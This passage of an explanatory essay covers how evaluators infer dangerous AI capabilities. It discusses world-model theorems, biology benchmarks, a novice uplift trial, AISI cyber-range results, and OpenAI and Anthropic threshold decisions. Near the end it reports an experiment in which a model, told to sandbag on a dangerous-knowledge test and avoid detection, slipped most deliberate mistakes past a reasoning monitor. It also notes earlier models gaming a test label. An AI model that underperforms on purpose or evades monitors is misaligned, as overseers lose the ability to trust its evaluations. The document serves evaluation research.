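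The distinction also affects an old dispute. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations of the world, because an agent can respond to the world itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. If this means that a general agent must learn how its environment behaves, the theorem supports their conclusion for the environments it covers. But Brooks could accept that and still deny that the agent has to represent this knowledge explicitly. Researchers would have to examine a particular agent's internals to find out whether it does.

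The theorem may also be less surprising than it first appears, because the goals in the proof are close to bets on how often something will happen, and an agent that bets well must in some sense have the odds right. A robot could be good at opening doors, fetching tools and finding its charger without being good at such bets, and the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would also support the result. Finding a set that looks more like ordinary work would make the theorem much more useful to evaluators.

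### Why a benchmark score is rarely enough

To apply the theorem to a real system, an evaluator has to show that the system satisfies the regret bound, and a benchmark score usually can't establish this. A model that scores 90% may fail the remaining items every time. If the best possible agent could do those items, the model's *δ* is 1 and the theorem gives no limit on the error. The score also doesn't show how well the best possible agent would do. A success rate of 48% is excellent if no agent could exceed 50%, but it is poor if success is always possible.

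The items are often unsuitable too. A multiple-choice answer shows at most which option the model ranks highest. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer because its games require sequences of moves, but it scores players against a human baseline rather than the best possible success rate. Work on a real computer also breaks the assumption that every state is reachable, since an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't go back and try again.

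The full procedure requires many questions, even in a tiny environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With ten tries each, an evaluator who narrowed down *k* by repeatedly halving the range would need about four questions per combination, or about 8,000 in all.

She must check the agent's performance as well as its choices. Suppose the robot switches at 9 instead of 7, as if the door opened 90% of the time. The procedure would return a figure near 0.9, which may describe what the robot has learned but is wrong about the door. The robot's performance would reveal the error, because when *k* is 8, it would choose "more than 8" and succeed 15% of the time instead of the 85% it could have achieved. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point. If an agent falls short of the regret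 bound on a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect model of the environment in which the same behaviour would meet the bound.

Lu and colleagues also show that any deterministic agent that decides using only the current state and the goal will break any given regret bound on some sufficiently deep goal, unless the agent is optimal. Small shortfalls can add up. An agent that did 99% as well as possible at each of 100 independent stages would succeed only 37% as often as the best possible agent. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose bound applies up to a fixed depth.

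Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. An agent may know a lot about the door and little about the rest of the building, which may be enough if its task depends on the door. For each transition, they ask questions whose best answers depend only on that transition's probability, and they certify the transition if the agent's choices are consistent with the true value. When *δ* is small, their limit on the error is tighter than the original one. In one comparison at a depth of 100, their limit was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original.

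A case study used a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. This is only one case, and the agent again planned with an explicit model. The transitions that passed also had more accurate estimates than the rest, but largely because the check keeps only transitions on which the agent's choices fit the truth.

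The check requires the evaluator to already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or records of past outcomes. She could use it to test whether an agent's choices about an important step fit the facts, but not to learn those facts from the agent.

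## Using the evidence in safety decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Several have published capability thresholds for this decision. OpenAI's are called High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human involvement. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, also separate known weapons from new ones.

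Developers cannot have someone make a weapon to test whether a model can help. They instead test components of the task, such as knowledge of laboratory work, and infer from the results whether the model has this dangerous capability.

### Inferring a capability from its components

An evaluator can rule out a capability if the model lacks a component that the capability requires. For example, if a project requires diagnosing failed experiments and a model can't do that, the model can't complete the project alone. This inference assumes that every way of reaching the result requires the component, and that the model lacks it. Even if the first assumption is true, a person or a software tool may be able to supply what the model lacks. The second may be false if the elicitation was poor, or if the model refused to answer or did badly on purpose.

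An evaluator can also conclude that a system has a capability because it has the components, but she then has to assume that her list of components is complete and that the system can combine them. The list may omit a component, such as skill with laboratory equipment. A model may also manage each step separately but fail over a long sequence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both inferences. OpenAI believes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it used four tests of laboratory knowledge to decide whether Astra reaches High. It based the thresholds on how well experts did.

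| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column gives an upper limit, because safety training can make a model refuse questions it could have answered. Astra passed three of the four thresholds on that basis, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. Adjusting for refusals changed the result for tacit knowledge, moving Astra from 17 points below the threshold to 10 above it.

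OpenAI didn't treat every component as necessary. If it had, Astra's low score on published protocols would have ruled out High. OpenAI was probably right, because a novice can get help with a published protocol elsewhere.

To rule out Critical, OpenAI relied on evidence that Astra lacks one component, the ability to design biological parts. It tested Astra on four prediction tasks. On one, predicting how small changes to a protein affect what it does, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction. It missed the other three thresholds too. OpenAI argues that predicting the effects of changes to a well-studied protein is easier than open-ended design, so a model that predicts them badly probably has limited ability to design something new.

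This argument is sensible, but OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary, and those for the three newest tests rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The Critical level also covers helping an expert, who might supply the design skill that the model lacks.

A low score can also have a cause unrelated to biology. On an older test, Astra had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one was right, so picking one at random should succeed about 20% of the time, yet Astra scored 0%. Perhaps it usually chose several, since the instructions didn't say how many were right. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test software.

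### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. OpenAI cites an average of 22.1% for 36 expert virologists. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra. The model scored 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had seen. SecureBio left out the questions that Astra refused.

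*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces another model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The High threshold instead concerns what a novice can do with a model. The novice has to ask useful questions, recognise wrong answers and do the work by hand.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions. Assessors didn't know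 which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2% of that group), as did five who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes, the trial can't exclude a large effect in either direction. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without models, access to models could have reduced it to as little as 1.6% or raised it to as much as 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

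Partial results were more favourable to the models. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, although this difference could also be chance (*p* = 0.059). The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it is better evidence of the likely size of the effect than of whether there is one.

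Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their scores on the virology test and similar benchmarks. They suggest that the tests overstate the models' value to novices because experts wrote the questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't use. Novices may also not have used the models well. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In DNA assembly, the models were often at fault because they recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

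The trial also casts doubt on experts' ideas about which components are hard. The researchers expected cell growing to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models succeeded. An evaluator who had ruled out success without a mentor would have been wrong about that task.

The trial ended in August 2025, so its participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. It doesn't measure what a novice could do with Astra, and neither does Astra's virology score. The researchers turned off the models' safety classifiers, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result. But they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since future users may have better models, more practice or software that connects a model to laboratory tools. The trial could also overstate what a novice working alone could do, because participants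 didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

### A 32-step cyberattack

Cyber evaluators can test a whole task safely because they can build a copy of a computer network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

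How reliable must a model be at each step to finish 30% of the time? If the steps were independent and equally hard, and *p* were the chance of success at each, then

p³² = 0.3, so p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

The model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps. But the assumptions behind this figure are unrealistic:

- Some steps are harder than others. If 31 steps always succeeded and one succeeded 30% of the time, the model would also finish 30% of its attempts, and improving that one step could bring the rate close to 100%.
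- Steps affect one another. Information found early can make later steps easier, and one misunderstanding can spoil several of them.
- A model can try a step again. Its success rate at a step therefore depends on how long the evaluator lets it continue. AISI allowed 100 million tokens and expects that a larger allowance would have improved the results.

The partial results give a rough check on whether every step was equally hard. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, or about 220 over ten attempts. The three full completions account for 96 of those, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success and each attempt ended at the first failure, the failed attempts would average only about 12. Seven failures are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the later steps were harder.

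Mythos Preview completed the simulated 32-step attack three times, but evaluators who relied on its scores on tests of separate skills would have ruled that out. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, each of which tests a specific skill. With a 73% chance at each of the 32 steps, a model would complete the attack about once in 24,000 attempts. The steps were presumably easier than the exercises on average, and the model could retry them.

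AISI concludes from the completions only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show a lack of skill with industrial systems. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be chance with so few attempts. The Cooling Tower results are stronger evidence, because even one completion shows that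 the newer version can finish the simulation. A conclusion that Mythos Preview lacked this capability would have been out of date as soon as Anthropic had trained the model further.

### Two decisions in September 2026

A model meets OpenAI's *Critical* threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and exploit them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had met the threshold.

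The benchmark evidence alone would not have been enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and also found two previously unknown flaws.

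OpenAI's strongest evidence came from attempts at the whole task. Its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

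These successes don't depend on any assumption about components, but the first condition refers to *many* systems, and OpenAI describes only two such targets. Results from the security company Irregular also give some reason for caution. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

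Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The companies may also use "hardened" for different levels of protection. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't disprove a success under other conditions, but they are relevant to how many systems it can defeat. OpenAI has good evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected systems by itself, but weaker evidence that it can break into "many" of them.

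Anthropic faced a different problem with Claude Opus 5.5, because nobody could safely demonstrate the capability in question. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but rules out CB-2 for two main reasons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across the evaluations. It also still had several of the weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, which limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

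This conclusion is inferred from missing components and a comparison, and it can be no more reliable than the verdict on Mythos 5.1. It also assumes that users can't make up for the weaknesses, which is more plausible for a lack of expert judgement than for a bad habit that a better prompt could correct.

Anthropic had given Claude Opus 5 the same classification in July. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model looked slightly better at virology than Mythos 5, yet Anthropic judged it weaker because it wasted effort checking its own work and made tasks more elaborate than necessary. Anthropic was right not to base its decision on the knowledge score alone. But an expert user might notice both habits and tell the model to stop, so an evaluator should test whether they persist under such instructions before relying on them as evidence of weakness.

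### The role of internal evidence

Both companies justify their decisions by what the models did. OpenAI cites benchmark scores and successful attacks as evidence that Astra is Critical. Anthropic cites its evaluations and the weaknesses they revealed. Neither explanation relies on a circuit or any other account of how the model works.

Internal methods may have had a supporting role at OpenAI. The company used what it calls probes to identify refusals in the biology tests, but the system card doesn't describe the probes. It also uses classifiers that monitor a model's activations for signs of cyber abuse, but these are safeguards for a model in use, and OpenAI doesn't offer them as evidence of what Astra can do.

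Evidence about mechanism would have added little to the cyber decision, since a working attack shows that the model has the capability, however it produced the attack. Such evidence could add more when a developer wants to rule out a capability, because a model may be hiding what it knows. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a program that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes. The same program caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

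Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. A probe that detected the right answer in a model's activations while the model gave a wrong one would help. Researchers would first have to show that the probe works on models whose hidden knowledge they can verify, and that it detects knowledge the model could use.

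### Matching the evidence to the decision

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If safeguards would do 1 unit of harm and a missed danger would do 50, safeguards that prevent the danger are worth having whenever its chance is above 1/50, or 2%. A developer can therefore be justified in treating a model as dangerous on evidence too incomplete to show that it is, but needs much stronger evidence to remove safeguards.

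| Decision | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Add safeguards as a precaution | Component tests and expert judgement that leave a serious possibility of danger |
| State that a model can do a task alone | Successful attempts at the whole task, with the defences it would face in use |
| Estimate how much a model helps people | A randomised trial with current models, the intended kind of user and enough successes to compare |
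| State that a model lacks a capability, or remove safeguards | Repeated failure at a step that no tool or user can supply, with strong elicitation and checks for deliberate failure, repeated for each new version |
| Rely on a model in cases that nobody can test | Success on tasks chosen to expose shortcuts, together with evidence that the mechanism will work in the new cases |
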